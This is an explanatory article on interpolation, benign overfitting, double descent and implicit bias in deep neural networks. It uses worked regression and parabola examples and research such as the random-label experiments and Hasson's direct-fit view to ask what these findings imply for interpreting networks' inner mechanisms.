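# Interpolation and generalisation in deep neural networks, and why they make interpretation difficult

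## What it means to interpolate, to generalise and to interpret

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks label medical scans, translate text and write the answers of chatbots. Nobody writes the rules that connect their inputs to their outputs, so interpretability research tries to find out, after training, what those rules are, or whether there are any. Part of the difficulty is statistical, because many networks have enough adjustable values to reproduce their training examples without error, including mistakes in the data, yet often do well on examples they were not trained on. Researchers disagree about what this combination implies about the networks' inner workings, partly because "interpolation" has at least three meanings in the literature.

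### Networks and training

The basic unit is the neuron, which holds a single number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function:

a = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

A common choice of g, and the example in *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024), is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, the last holds the answer, and each layer in between computes its values from those of the layer before. A "deep" network has several of these middle layers. The weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, stay fixed while the network processes an input, but the activations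 change with every input.

Training searches for good parameters. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers; for a network that predicts a number, the usual loss is the average squared difference. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated small steps. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation calculates these changes efficiently, working from the output layer back towards the input. The procedure uses only the loss to adjust the parameters, regardless of whether a person could state the resulting rule.

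A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Even a toy network can have far more parameters than training examples. For a neuroscience demonstration in *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) trained a network with one input, three layers of 300 neurons and one output on 10,000 points from one curve. The network has about 180,600 weights.

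Generalisation means accurate prediction on inputs that were not in the training data. Training error is the loss on the training examples, and test error is the loss on examples that the researchers held back. Researchers ultimately want to know what *Fit without fear*, a survey of learning theory (Belkin, 2021), calls the expected loss, which is the average loss over all the data that the same source could supply. They can't collect all of that data, so they use test error as an estimate. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that future inputs resemble the held-back examples.

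### Five points on a parabola

Hasson and colleagues use noisy points on a parabola to contrast different kinds of fit, and a version with five points can be worked out by hand. Suppose the true rule is y = x², and someone measures y at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with an instrument that reads alternately half a unit too high and half a unit too low. The readings are 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5.

One way to fit the five readings is with the parabola that has the smallest squared error, roughly y = 1.14x² − 0.19, which misses all of them. A fourth-degree polynomial, y = (x⁴ − x²)/3 + ½, goes through all five. So does a chain of straight segments from each reading to the next. A fourth curve adds a very narrow spike to the best-fitting parabola at each reading, just tall enough to reach it. Each curve's test error is its error against the true values at x = ±0.5 and ±1.5.

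| Curve | Training error | Test error | Prediction at x = 3 (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting parabola | 0.18 | 0.02 | 10.1 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 0.35 | 24.5 |
| Straight segments | 0 | 0.06 | none |
| Parabola with spikes | 0 | 0.02 | 10.1 |

Three of these curves have zero training error, but their test errors differ by a factor of more than ten. As Belkin points out, infinitely many functions minimise the training loss, so something other than fit to the training data must determine which one training produces.

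A single compact rule is not necessarily the right one. The polynomial is a global rule, with one formula for the whole line, but it is the worst predictor in the table. The segments are four separate equations, each valid over its own stretch, and they predict rather well between the readings.

The spiked parabola combines a global rule with five local exceptions. The exceptions are memorisation in the strict sense, since each one gets a training example right through information specific to that example. *Mind the spikes* (2023) studies estimators with this structure, in which a smooth component predicts and a spiky component fits the noise. It proves that they can approach the best possible predictor as data accumulate while still passing through every noisy point. Random forests, a standard method that takes a vote among many decision trees, behave similarly. *Explaining the Success of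 AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) plots individual trees and shows that each gets thin strips of the input space wrong, and that the vote shrinks those strips to small regions.

### Three senses of interpolation

For learning theorists such as Belkin, a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, noise included. An exact fit is a relation between a model's outputs and its training set, so anyone can check it without knowing how the model computes. In the philosophical literature, for instance *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), an exact fit that also predicts new data well is called benign interpolation.

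In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a convex-hull definition of interpolation. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, which means that it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The point x = 1.5 qualifies because it is half of 1 plus half of 2. The point x = 3 lies outside the hull, so predicting there is extrapolation. The definition does not depend on the model, so every curve in the table interpolates at 1.5, including the parabola that misses all the readings. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this geometric sense with zero training loss.

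The term "local interpolation" describes how a model arrives at its answer. Hasson and colleagues describe it as the use of "simple, local heuristics, like nearest neighbors or averaging", with no model of the rule that generated the data. The straight segments work this way, since their value at 1.5 depends only on the readings at 1 and 2. If the reading at −2 had been one unit higher, the segments would give the same value at 1.5, while the polynomial would drop by about 0.04 there and rise by one unit at x = 3.

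A method can have either of these properties without the other. The polynomial fits exactly but is not local. An average of the three nearest readings is local but does not fit exactly, since at x = 1 it gives 1.83, where the reading was 0.5. Zero training error therefore does not by itself show that a network predicts from nearby training examples. What counts as "nearby" also depends on how similarity is measured. Two photographs of one face can differ in almost every pixel, so a network that interpolates between similar faces must first compute what makes them similar, and that computation might itself follow a rule.

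The shape of the curve also doesn't show whether a rule or a patchwork produced the outputs. Belkin plots a simple ReLU model with 3,000 parameters whose graph looks perfectly smooth, although it consists entirely of straight pieces. Someone has to look at the computation to tell which produced the outputs.

### Two aims of interpretation

If a machine returns 16 for 4 and 25 for 5, "It squares whole numbers" is a good summary. Inside, the machine might multiply the number by itself, add up odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16), or look up the answer in a table that stops at 100. The summary fits all three methods equally well for inputs up to 100, but the table has no answer for 101.

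*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A "descriptively accurate" explanation, a term Elton takes from earlier work, reproduces a large share of a model's input–output behaviour, whether or not it matches anything inside the model. A mechanistic explanation follows, approximately but faithfully, the transformations that the model performs on the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the current survey of the field, makes much the same division. Behavioural interpretability treats the model as a black box and studies its outputs on a finite set of inputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines its activations and parameters.

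Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, observes that the mathematical details of a network are entirely open to inspection, but that the high-level rules governing it remain out of reach. A printout of the 180,600 weights in Hasson's network, along with the arithmetic, would be a complete account of what the network does, but it would be useless to almost any reader. A mechanistic explanation has to be much shorter than the weights and still track the same steps. Duede calls identifying the high-level rules impossible, but the difficulty of reading a printout is not enough to support that claim.

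Elton illustrates the gap between summary and mechanism with a network he helped build. In *Accurately identifying vertebral levels in large datasets*, Elton, Sandfort and colleagues (2020) trained it to find L1, the uppermost vertebra of the lower back, in CT scans. Neighbouring vertebrae look much alike, so a radiologist finds L1 by scanning down from the top to T12, the last vertebra with ribs, and taking the next one below. Trained on 249 scans, the network identified L1 with 98% accuracy on 40 test scans from another hospital, with a median error of 4.5 mm along the length of the body. "It marks the bone below the last ribs" is therefore a good summary of its outputs.

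This account of the mechanism may well be wrong. The team had hypothesised that a network could learn to use landmarks roughly as radiologists do. Elton came to doubt this because he had found the models brittle, and he suggests that they probably do something cruder, such as locating the bright object just above the kidneys. He inferred this and did not measure what the network was responding to. The team's accuracy figures do look unsteady (88% with 189 training scans, 77% with 215, then 98% with 249), though with 40 test scans some of that variation could be chance. In a result that bears more directly on the ribs, a network trained on only 22 scans to mark L1 alone found it 40% of the time, while one also trained to mark T12 and its ribs found L1 73% of the time. Perhaps the first network made little use of the ribs, at least with so few training scans. However, extra labels can help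 for other reasons, and none of these results shows what the final network did.

The difference matters for unusual patients, such as the about 8% of people whose twelfth ribs are rudimentary or missing. In these patients, a rule about ribs and a rule about kidneys can pick out different bones, and a doctor can't use a summary based on ordinary spines to predict which one the network will mark.

### The vocabulary of mechanisms

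Researchers who look for mechanisms describe them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour connected with it. In the vertebra network, "this bone has ribs" could be a feature if the network represents it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one behaviour. A circuit for the radiologist's method would link the components that detect ribs to those that select the bone beneath the lowest pair.

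Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features this way, but a reading of one feature then picks up some of the others. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can respond to several things for other reasons.

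A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting such mixed activations into separate features. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations h from a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero for any given input. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the candidate feature directions. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Some of the directions that come out turn out to have no causal role in the network, so a readable label for a direction is not yet evidence of a mechanism.

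That evidence concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The usual test is to intervene on the network. If somebody claims that a rib circuit finds L1, they can overwrite that circuit's activations with values from another scan and see whether the mark moves as it should if the claim is true.

Elton expects such efforts to meet a basic obstacle in networks trained on complex data. In double descent, test error can fall a second time as models grow past the point where they fit their training data exactly. Elton takes this as a sign that networks interpolate locally and extract no high-level rules. But other researchers have recovered working algorithms from small trained networks. This leaves open what exact fit and good prediction imply about a network's computation, and whether that computation follows a logic that people can describe.

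## Why networks that fit their training data exactly can still predict well

Statistical learning theory has traditionally explained good prediction by limits on what a family of models can fit. If a family is too rigid to fit arbitrary data, and one member fits the training data anyway, the fit is probably not a coincidence and should carry over to new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* sets out the theorem behind this reasoning. When a family's capacity (its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels) is finite and there is enough data, training error is probably close to true error for every member at once. However, successful neural networks turned out to be flexible enough to fit even meaningless labels.

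### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. They trained several networks on the true labels, then gave every training photograph a random label and trained again with the same settings. The first two networks below are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

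| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks also fitted every true training label. After training on random labels, they did no better on new photographs than guessing, which gets 10% right, because random labels carry no information about the photographs. Yet the networks fitted these labels easily. Training took longer by only a small constant factor, and the networks could even fit images made of pure noise. When the team randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily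 towards 90% as the fraction grew. Networks trained on partly random labels therefore learned the remaining pattern and fitted the noise as well.

The result also holds at a larger scale. Without any retuning, a bigger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The network, the images and the training procedure are the same in both runs. Any quantity that depends only on these has the same value for both, and so cannot explain why one run ends at 86% and the other at 10%. This disposes of VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. It also disposes of Rademacher complexity, which for labels of +1 and −1 is

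R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where the σᵢ are coin flips, h ranges over the family, and E averages over the flips. R measures how well the best member of the family matches random labels. For a family that matches them perfectly R is 1, its highest possible value, and the resulting limit on test error is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when someone swaps one training example, fails for a related reason: it is a property of the training procedure and takes no account of the labels.

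Another possible explanation was regularisation, a set of techniques that limit how freely a model fits its training data. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and data augmentation trains on altered copies of each image. Without them, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but random guessing there gives 0.1%. Regularisation evidently helps, but networks keep most of their ability to generalise without it.

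The classical theorems still hold, but networks that fit noise fall outside their conditions, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains. A sharper bound of the same kind would not help. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, a network that fits its training data exactly has zero training error but at least 10% error on new data with the same noise. The gap stays at 10 points or more however much data the network trains on, so no theorem that guarantees a small gap can cover it. The random labels alone do not rule out bounds that use more information about the trained model, such as how decisively it classifies each example.

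Memorising also takes relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one middle layer and 2n + d weights can give any outputs to any n examples with d input values each. Their construction projects the examples onto separate points on a line, then starts one ReLU neuron just before each point. Each neuron outputs zero to the left of its start, so it can correct the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. With 102,352 weights, such a network can give any single output to each CIFAR-10 photograph, cropped as in the experiments, and this is less than a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest network in the table.

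### Why error peaks where exact fit begins

The fourth-degree polynomial that passed through all five readings of the parabola predicted worst of the four curves. It has five coefficients, just enough for five readings, so only one such polynomial exists, however much the noise distorts its shape. With many more coefficients, an exact fit can predict well. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post, shows gradient descent fitting a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points. The curve passes through every point and still stays close to the true curve.

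We can calculate the effect for linear regression with 100 training examples, each with p independent, normally distributed features of variance 1 and a noisy label. When p is below 100, ordinary least squares has a single best answer, which does not fit the data exactly. When p is above 100, infinitely many answers fit exactly, and a common choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. On average, noise in the training labels adds p/(99 − p) times its variance to test error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) times its variance when p is above 101.

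| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added test error, as a multiple of the noise variance | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At exactly 100 features the average is infinite. The model then has to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns, and some combination of features usually hardly varies across the training examples. Fitting the noise along that combination takes enormous weights, which cause large errors on a new input where the combination has a different value. Extra features give the model other ways to fit the same noise, and the smallest-norm solution spreads it over all of them in small amounts.

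Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this pattern double descent and found it in several kinds of model. One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and a network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the weights on that layer's N outputs. As N increased, test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model was useless as a classifier. With larger N, test error fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at this threshold and then shrank. In a version with ten data points and random ReLU neurons, the norm dropped from about 695 with 40 neurons to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

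Their explanation is that a larger family of functions contains more that fit the data, including smoother ones, and that smoothness suits the problems they studied. They saw a similar curve when training adjusted every layer. With 4,000 digits in ten classes, the peak for a network with one middle layer came near 40,000 parameters (about 50 neurons), which is the number of examples times the number of classes.

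Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, took the question to deeper networks. They trained 18-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised, and again the peak came where training error first approached zero. They located the threshold with a quantity that they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure gets close to zero training error:

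EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε. The paper sets ε at 0.1 and acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose this value. Effective model complexity depends on the whole procedure, so it grows with training time as well as with model size. A large network's test error can therefore fall, rise and fall again during a single run, peaking near the threshold where the network can only just fit its training data. More data can also increase test error by moving this threshold. At some sizes, translation models trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than models of the same size trained on 4,000, because the larger set brought them closer to the threshold.

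Nakkiran and colleagues offer the mechanism as an intuition for deep networks. They suggest that effectively only one model fits the training data at the threshold, and that making it fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its overall structure. In support of this, they found that averaging several networks, which cancels part of the sensitivity to noise, helps most around the threshold. They still consider a full explanation an open question.

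The double descent peak is strongest with noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly saw a plateau, though on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared without added noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is no longer expected under common practices such as early stopping, where training ends before the fit is complete. The peak is therefore less useful as a guide to deployed networks, though its absence in a well-run project is not evidence against the theory.

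The double descent curve was already known before 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, which used smallest-norm linear regression on artificial data. Opper and colleagues published a theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data that were much like the later ones. Some methods in this older work, such as the linear support vector machine, showed no peak, so double descent depends on how a method chooses its fit as well as on the number of parameters.

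### How a model can absorb noise without much harm

The table of added error doesn't show how much of the real pattern the fit keeps. With 10,000 equally variable features, the smallest-norm fit adds little noise but keeps only about 1% of the true weights, because it spreads the real pattern as thinly as the noise. To predict well, a fit must keep the pattern while spreading the noise across many features. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens.

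Consider 100 training examples again, now with one strong feature of variance 1 and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.0001 each. The label is β times the strong feature plus noise of variance σ², and the weak features have no bearing on it. Write X for the table of inputs, with one row per example, and y for the list of labels. The smallest-norm exact fit is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The matrix XXᵀ records how much each pair of training inputs overlaps. An example's 10,000 weak features contribute 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to its overlap with itself, but only about 0.01, with random sign, to its overlap with any other example. If s is the list of the strong feature's 100 values, XXᵀ is therefore close to ssᵀ + I, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the weight on the strong feature:

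w₁ ≈ (β sᵀs + sᵀε) / (1 + sᵀs)

where ε is the list of noise values. Since sᵀs is about 100, the true coefficient β shrinks by a factor of 100/101, or about 1%. The noise also disturbs this weight a little, which adds about 1% of σ² to test error. Ordinary regression on the strong feature alone would pay about the same price.

The weak features must fit whatever the strong one leaves unexplained, which is nearly all of the noise. Each gets a weight with a magnitude of about 0.1σ. On a training example, the 10,000 small contributions add up to exactly the missing amount, because the weights were fitted to make them do so. On a new example, each contribution is about 0.001σ with an effectively random sign, so they add up to about 0.001σ × √10,000 = 0.1σ in magnitude. The square of that is another 1% of σ².

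Training error is therefore zero, while test error is about 1.02σ², compared with σ² for a perfect predictor. The shrinkage adds a negligible amount to test error unless β is very large compared with the noise. Fitting the 100 noisy labels exactly raises test error by about one per cent.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers the general case. Order the variances of the features' independent directions from large to small, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let k be the number of strong ones. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

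σ² ( k/n + n/R ), where R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², summed over i > k

R is an effective count of the weak directions. In the example k is 1, n is 100 and R is 10,000, so the two terms are 1/100 and 100/10,000, matching the two contributions of 1%. Recovering the signal also requires the total variance of the weak features to be small compared with n. If each weak feature had variance 0.01, together they would contribute 100 to each example's overlap with itself, and the strong coefficient would shrink by half. With only 200 weak features, the noise would be spread over too few directions and would add roughly its own variance to test error.

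These conditions are strict. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the true relationship is not linear, the smallest-norm linear fit generally does not approach the best linear predictor as the amount of data grows. Bartlett and colleagues say that their results do not apply directly to deep networks. A very wide network behaves approximately like a linear model in a huge number of features, but those features are not independent in the way the proof requires. The example does show that a model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible.

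### Which exact fit training finds

Models that fit their training data exactly can differ in how well they generalise, as the curves through the parabola readings did. Zhang and colleagues note that one could deliberately build a model that generalises badly by fitting it to both the training data and test data with random labels. Training does not normally produce such a model. The usual explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some exact fits rather than others without any term in the loss that rewards them.

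A single training example illustrates this tendency. Suppose the input is (1, 2), the label is 5, and the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit exactly. With squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input. Starting from (0, 0), the weights can therefore only move along the direction (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2), which has the smallest norm of all the exact fits. On a new input of (2, −1), these weights predict 0, while (5, 0) predicts 10.

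The same reasoning works for n examples. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero end up in the form w = Xᵀα for some list of numbers α. An exact fit requires Xw = y, so XXᵀα = y. Solving for α gives the smallest-norm fit from the regression example. Weights that start elsewhere can reach a different fit, because training doesn't change the part of their initial value that is orthogonal to every training input.

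It is less clear why nonlinear models that fit their training data exactly can predict well. Even in simple cases, a smaller norm does not always go with better prediction. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the handwritten digits with a standard image filter before fitting them exactly, test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects more generally to explanations that call the chosen fit "simple". A classical theorem connects the capacity of a whole family of models to prediction, but no comparable theorem exists for the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on the language used to describe it. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension. In Communications of the ACM, Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University says that attempts to characterise the bias of neural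 networks formally have failed, and that such a characterisation may not exist.

Some researchers instead explain generalisation by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), flat solutions take up more volume as parameters are added, which makes them easier for training to find. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues show that a linear model's loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, yet linear models also show double descent.

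In *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, Sun and Lin (2026) prove that a training method designed to seek flat solutions keeps the gap between training and test loss small. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem applies to networks with one very wide middle layer when training adjusts only the first set of weights and an exact fit lies near the starting point. It also covers ordinary gradient descent, where the setting that controls the search for flatness is zero, so it does not show that flatness is the reason for the small gap.

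If most exact fits predicted well, though, we would hardly need a bias to explain why trained networks do. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) argued roughly that most do predict well. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, reach a different conclusion for linear classifiers that classify all the training data correctly. They prove that when the dimensions sufficiently outnumber the examples, all but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same accuracy on new data. Over a wide range of settings, that accuracy is lower than gradient descent's.

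Exact fits can differ greatly in accuracy. One of their models has two round clouds of points, one for each class. Suppose there is one example per 100 dimensions, and each cloud's centre lies five standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres. Their equations then give about 57% accuracy for the typical exact fit, barely better than chance, and about 99% for the smallest-norm exact fit.

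Chen and El Alaoui trace the 2020 paper's different conclusion to an implicit assumption that holds only when the distance between the classes grows with the number of dimensions. With centres ten times as far apart in the same example, the typical exact fit reaches about 97%, and good classifiers are abundant, as the 2020 paper concluded. When the classes are closer together, good classifiers are extremely rare, and the training procedure has to select them. Nobody has a comparable count for deep networks, so it is unclear which case they resemble more.

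### Which systems fit their data exactly

The standard example of a network that fits its training data exactly is an image classifier trained for long enough on a fixed set of labelled pictures, without much regularisation. In common practice, even these classifiers often don't reach an exact fit. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Inception V3 got 92.2% of its ImageNet training labels right with its usual regularisers on, and 99.5% with all of them off. Belkin and colleagues estimate that an exact fit to ImageNet might take about a billion parameters, one for each combination of example and class, and suggest that the classical U-shaped curve better describes networks below that size. Inception V3 is far smaller, yet it nearly fitted the labels. That result is compatible with the estimate if ranking the right class first is easier than matching all 1,000 target numbers.

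Diffusion models, which generate images, show that fitting the training data exactly can do harm. Training adds random noise to an image and teaches the network to predict the noise, which is a regression problem. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, tested whether larger networks are harmless in this setting, using networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters trained on small grey photographs of faces. Each of the n training images came with m fixed draws of noise. In a simplified model that they could solve, test loss started to rise when the model had about n parameters and peaked when it had about n × m. Past the peak, test loss fell again but levelled off above its first minimum.

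The cause is that a diffusion model's training loss determines its output throughout the cloud of noisy copies around each image, whereas the training labels in ordinary regression fix the output only at isolated points. The function that does best on the training images, averaged over all possible noise, returns every noisy image to one of them. Gradient descent's bias still operates, but it leads towards a function that reproduces the training set. Typical training uses one or two thousand noisy copies per image, which puts the peak far beyond ordinary model sizes, so models in use sit on the rising part of the curve. Large networks that stop training early avoid the problem and give the best results.

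Large language models mostly do not fit their data exactly during their main training. Developers train them on most of the text only once or a few times, and the training loss stays well above zero. This is partly because many passages could continue in several ways, and partly because on a first pass the model has to predict each passage before it could have memorised it, so the loss at that stage behaves much like test loss. Passages that recur many times can be an exception, as can fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, if it repeats them often enough. Exact fit is therefore the wrong starting point for an argument about how a language model as a whole works internally.

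### From exact fit to mechanism

When a network fits random labels exactly, the labels set a minimum length for any explanation of its answers. A random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits. Any account of the small Inception network that reproduces its answers on those photographs must be at least roughly that long, whatever features and circuits it describes. This is much shorter than a list of 1.65 million weights, but far longer than a handful of rules. The argument is much weaker for true labels, because a rule may predict most of them from the pictures, and only the rest have to be stored one by one.

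In the regression example, the rule "multiply the strong feature by 0.99β" reproduces the model's predictions on new inputs to within about 0.14σ and correctly describes one of the model's weights. It does not explain how the model fits the noise in its training labels, which it does through 10,000 other weights, each almost meaningless on its own. Someone interpreting the model can ignore those weights when explaining how it treats new inputs, but must account for them to explain why its training error is zero.

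That model applies one linear formula to every input, and models of its kind show both benign overfitting and double descent. So neither these findings nor an exact fit shows that a network predicts by combining nearby examples. They do not rule it out either, since the straight segments through the parabola readings did combine nearby examples.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* separates two easily confused questions: what a trained model has learned, and how it came to learn it. Results on exact fit bear mainly on the second. They explain least about the network's features, which interpretability researchers most want to understand. Regression theory takes the features as given, one strong and 10,000 weak. In a deep network, training also has to construct the features, and Boaz Barak of Harvard calls this the main difference between neural networks and kernel machines, the older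 methods that much of the theory covers. Neither training error nor test error can show whether a network has built a feature like "this bone has ribs", or whether it uses it.

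## The view that networks interpolate locally and hold no rules to describe

Some researchers doubt that networks contain many such features. In their view, a network predicts well because it has trained on so many examples that a new input nearly always falls close to some of them, and any rules that seem to appear inside it are by-products of the data. Hasson and colleagues developed this idea mainly as a theory of the brain. Elton adopted it and concluded that networks trained on complex data are inherently hard to interpret.

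### Direct fit

Hasson and colleagues criticise a habit in their own field, neuroscience. An experimenter studying face recognition typically varies one or two properties of a picture, holds everything else constant, and looks for neurons whose activity follows the change. Hasson and colleagues suspect that the simple codes found this way mostly reflect the design of the experiment. A cubic millimetre of cortex has roughly 300 million adjustable connections, so the brain may not need compact rules. They propose that the brain learns much as species evolve, by blind adjustment towards whatever works.

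Hasson and colleagues distinguish three ways of fitting data. An "ideal fit" recovers the rule that generated the data, such as the parabola behind a set of noisy points. An "explosive overfit" passes through every point but swings wildly in between. Like the explosive overfit, a "direct fit" has far more parameters than the ideal fit, but regularisation keeps it smooth between the points. It does not represent the rule explicitly. They call the region that the training examples span the "interpolation zone" and use "extrapolation" for prediction anywhere outside it.

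Three simulations illustrate the idea. In the first, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 slightly noisy points from a sine wave between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Inside the training range, its predictions matched the true curve as well as the sine formula's did. Outside that range they were poor, whereas the formula, which has a single free parameter, would have been right everywhere.

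The second simulation used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It received 100 values covering one second of a sine wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 Hz, except for exactly 3 and 4 Hz. The trained network continued waves of 3 and 4 Hz correctly but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 Hz.

For the third, the team went back to the first network and changed the data. The curve was still a sine wave between −5 and 5, but outside that range it followed a random walk, wandering up and down by chance. After training on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, the network accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. The sine formula would have failed over two-thirds of the range. Hasson and colleagues think that much of the real world is like this third curve. If so, a flexible fit to a lot of data does better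 than an elegant rule, and the network's failure outside its training range matters less as that range widens.

They anticipate the reply that the first network did learn the sine function, at least between −5 and 5. In their view, any trace of the function in the network is "an incidental or emergent byproduct" of the data and the fitting procedure, since the same network would have fitted almost anything.

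The first simulation shows that the network held no sine rule that worked beyond its training range. It is much weaker evidence about what the network computed inside that range, where the training points were only about 0.001 apart and nearly any smooth method would do well. If the curve was y = sin x, even joining neighbouring noiseless points with straight lines would miss it by about a ten-millionth at most. Failure outside the range doesn't show that the computation was local either, since the fourth-degree polynomial through the parabola readings was a global formula and also failed outside its range. Hasson and colleagues only compared the network's outputs with the true curve. A direct test would change some training values near −5 and check whether the predictions near 5 changed.

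The third simulation is a better example of a network without a short description. A random walk follows no rule, so any accurate description of the network's outputs must be about as long as the walk. But the team put that irregularity into the data. With the sine data, "sin x, between −5 and 5" summarises the outputs briefly and accurately, and nobody checked whether the computation could be described as briefly.

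### Faces and the five conditions

Hasson and colleagues use the random-label experiments to ask when a direct fit generalises. The network and the images are the same whether the labels are true or random, so they look for the difference mainly in the world that supplies the data. They list five conditions:

1. The world has a stable structure. People remain recognisable as they age, but recognition would fail if they occasionally swapped noses.
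2. The training examples sample that world densely and widely.
3. The network has a high-dimensional space for encoding inputs. Each property of the world is spread over many units, and each unit takes part in encoding many properties.
4. Training pursues a suitable objective. A set of face photographs can be sorted in countless ways, and sorting by identity is more useful than sorting by eyelash length.
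5. Regularisation prevents explosive overfitting.

The third condition makes single units hard to interpret even when the network works well.

Their main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015 with 22 layers and 140 million parameters. It converts the 145,200 numbers in a colour photograph into 128 numbers, which give the photograph a position in a 128-dimensional space. Training moved photographs of the same person closer together in this space and photographs of different people further apart. With 200 million training images of 8 million people, FaceNet reached 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks, and it also worked on people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues explain this by saying that the training set was so dense that almost any face falls between faces the network has already fitted. They expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces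 if it is trained only on Western ones, and to perform more like a human if it is trained on about 5,000 people.

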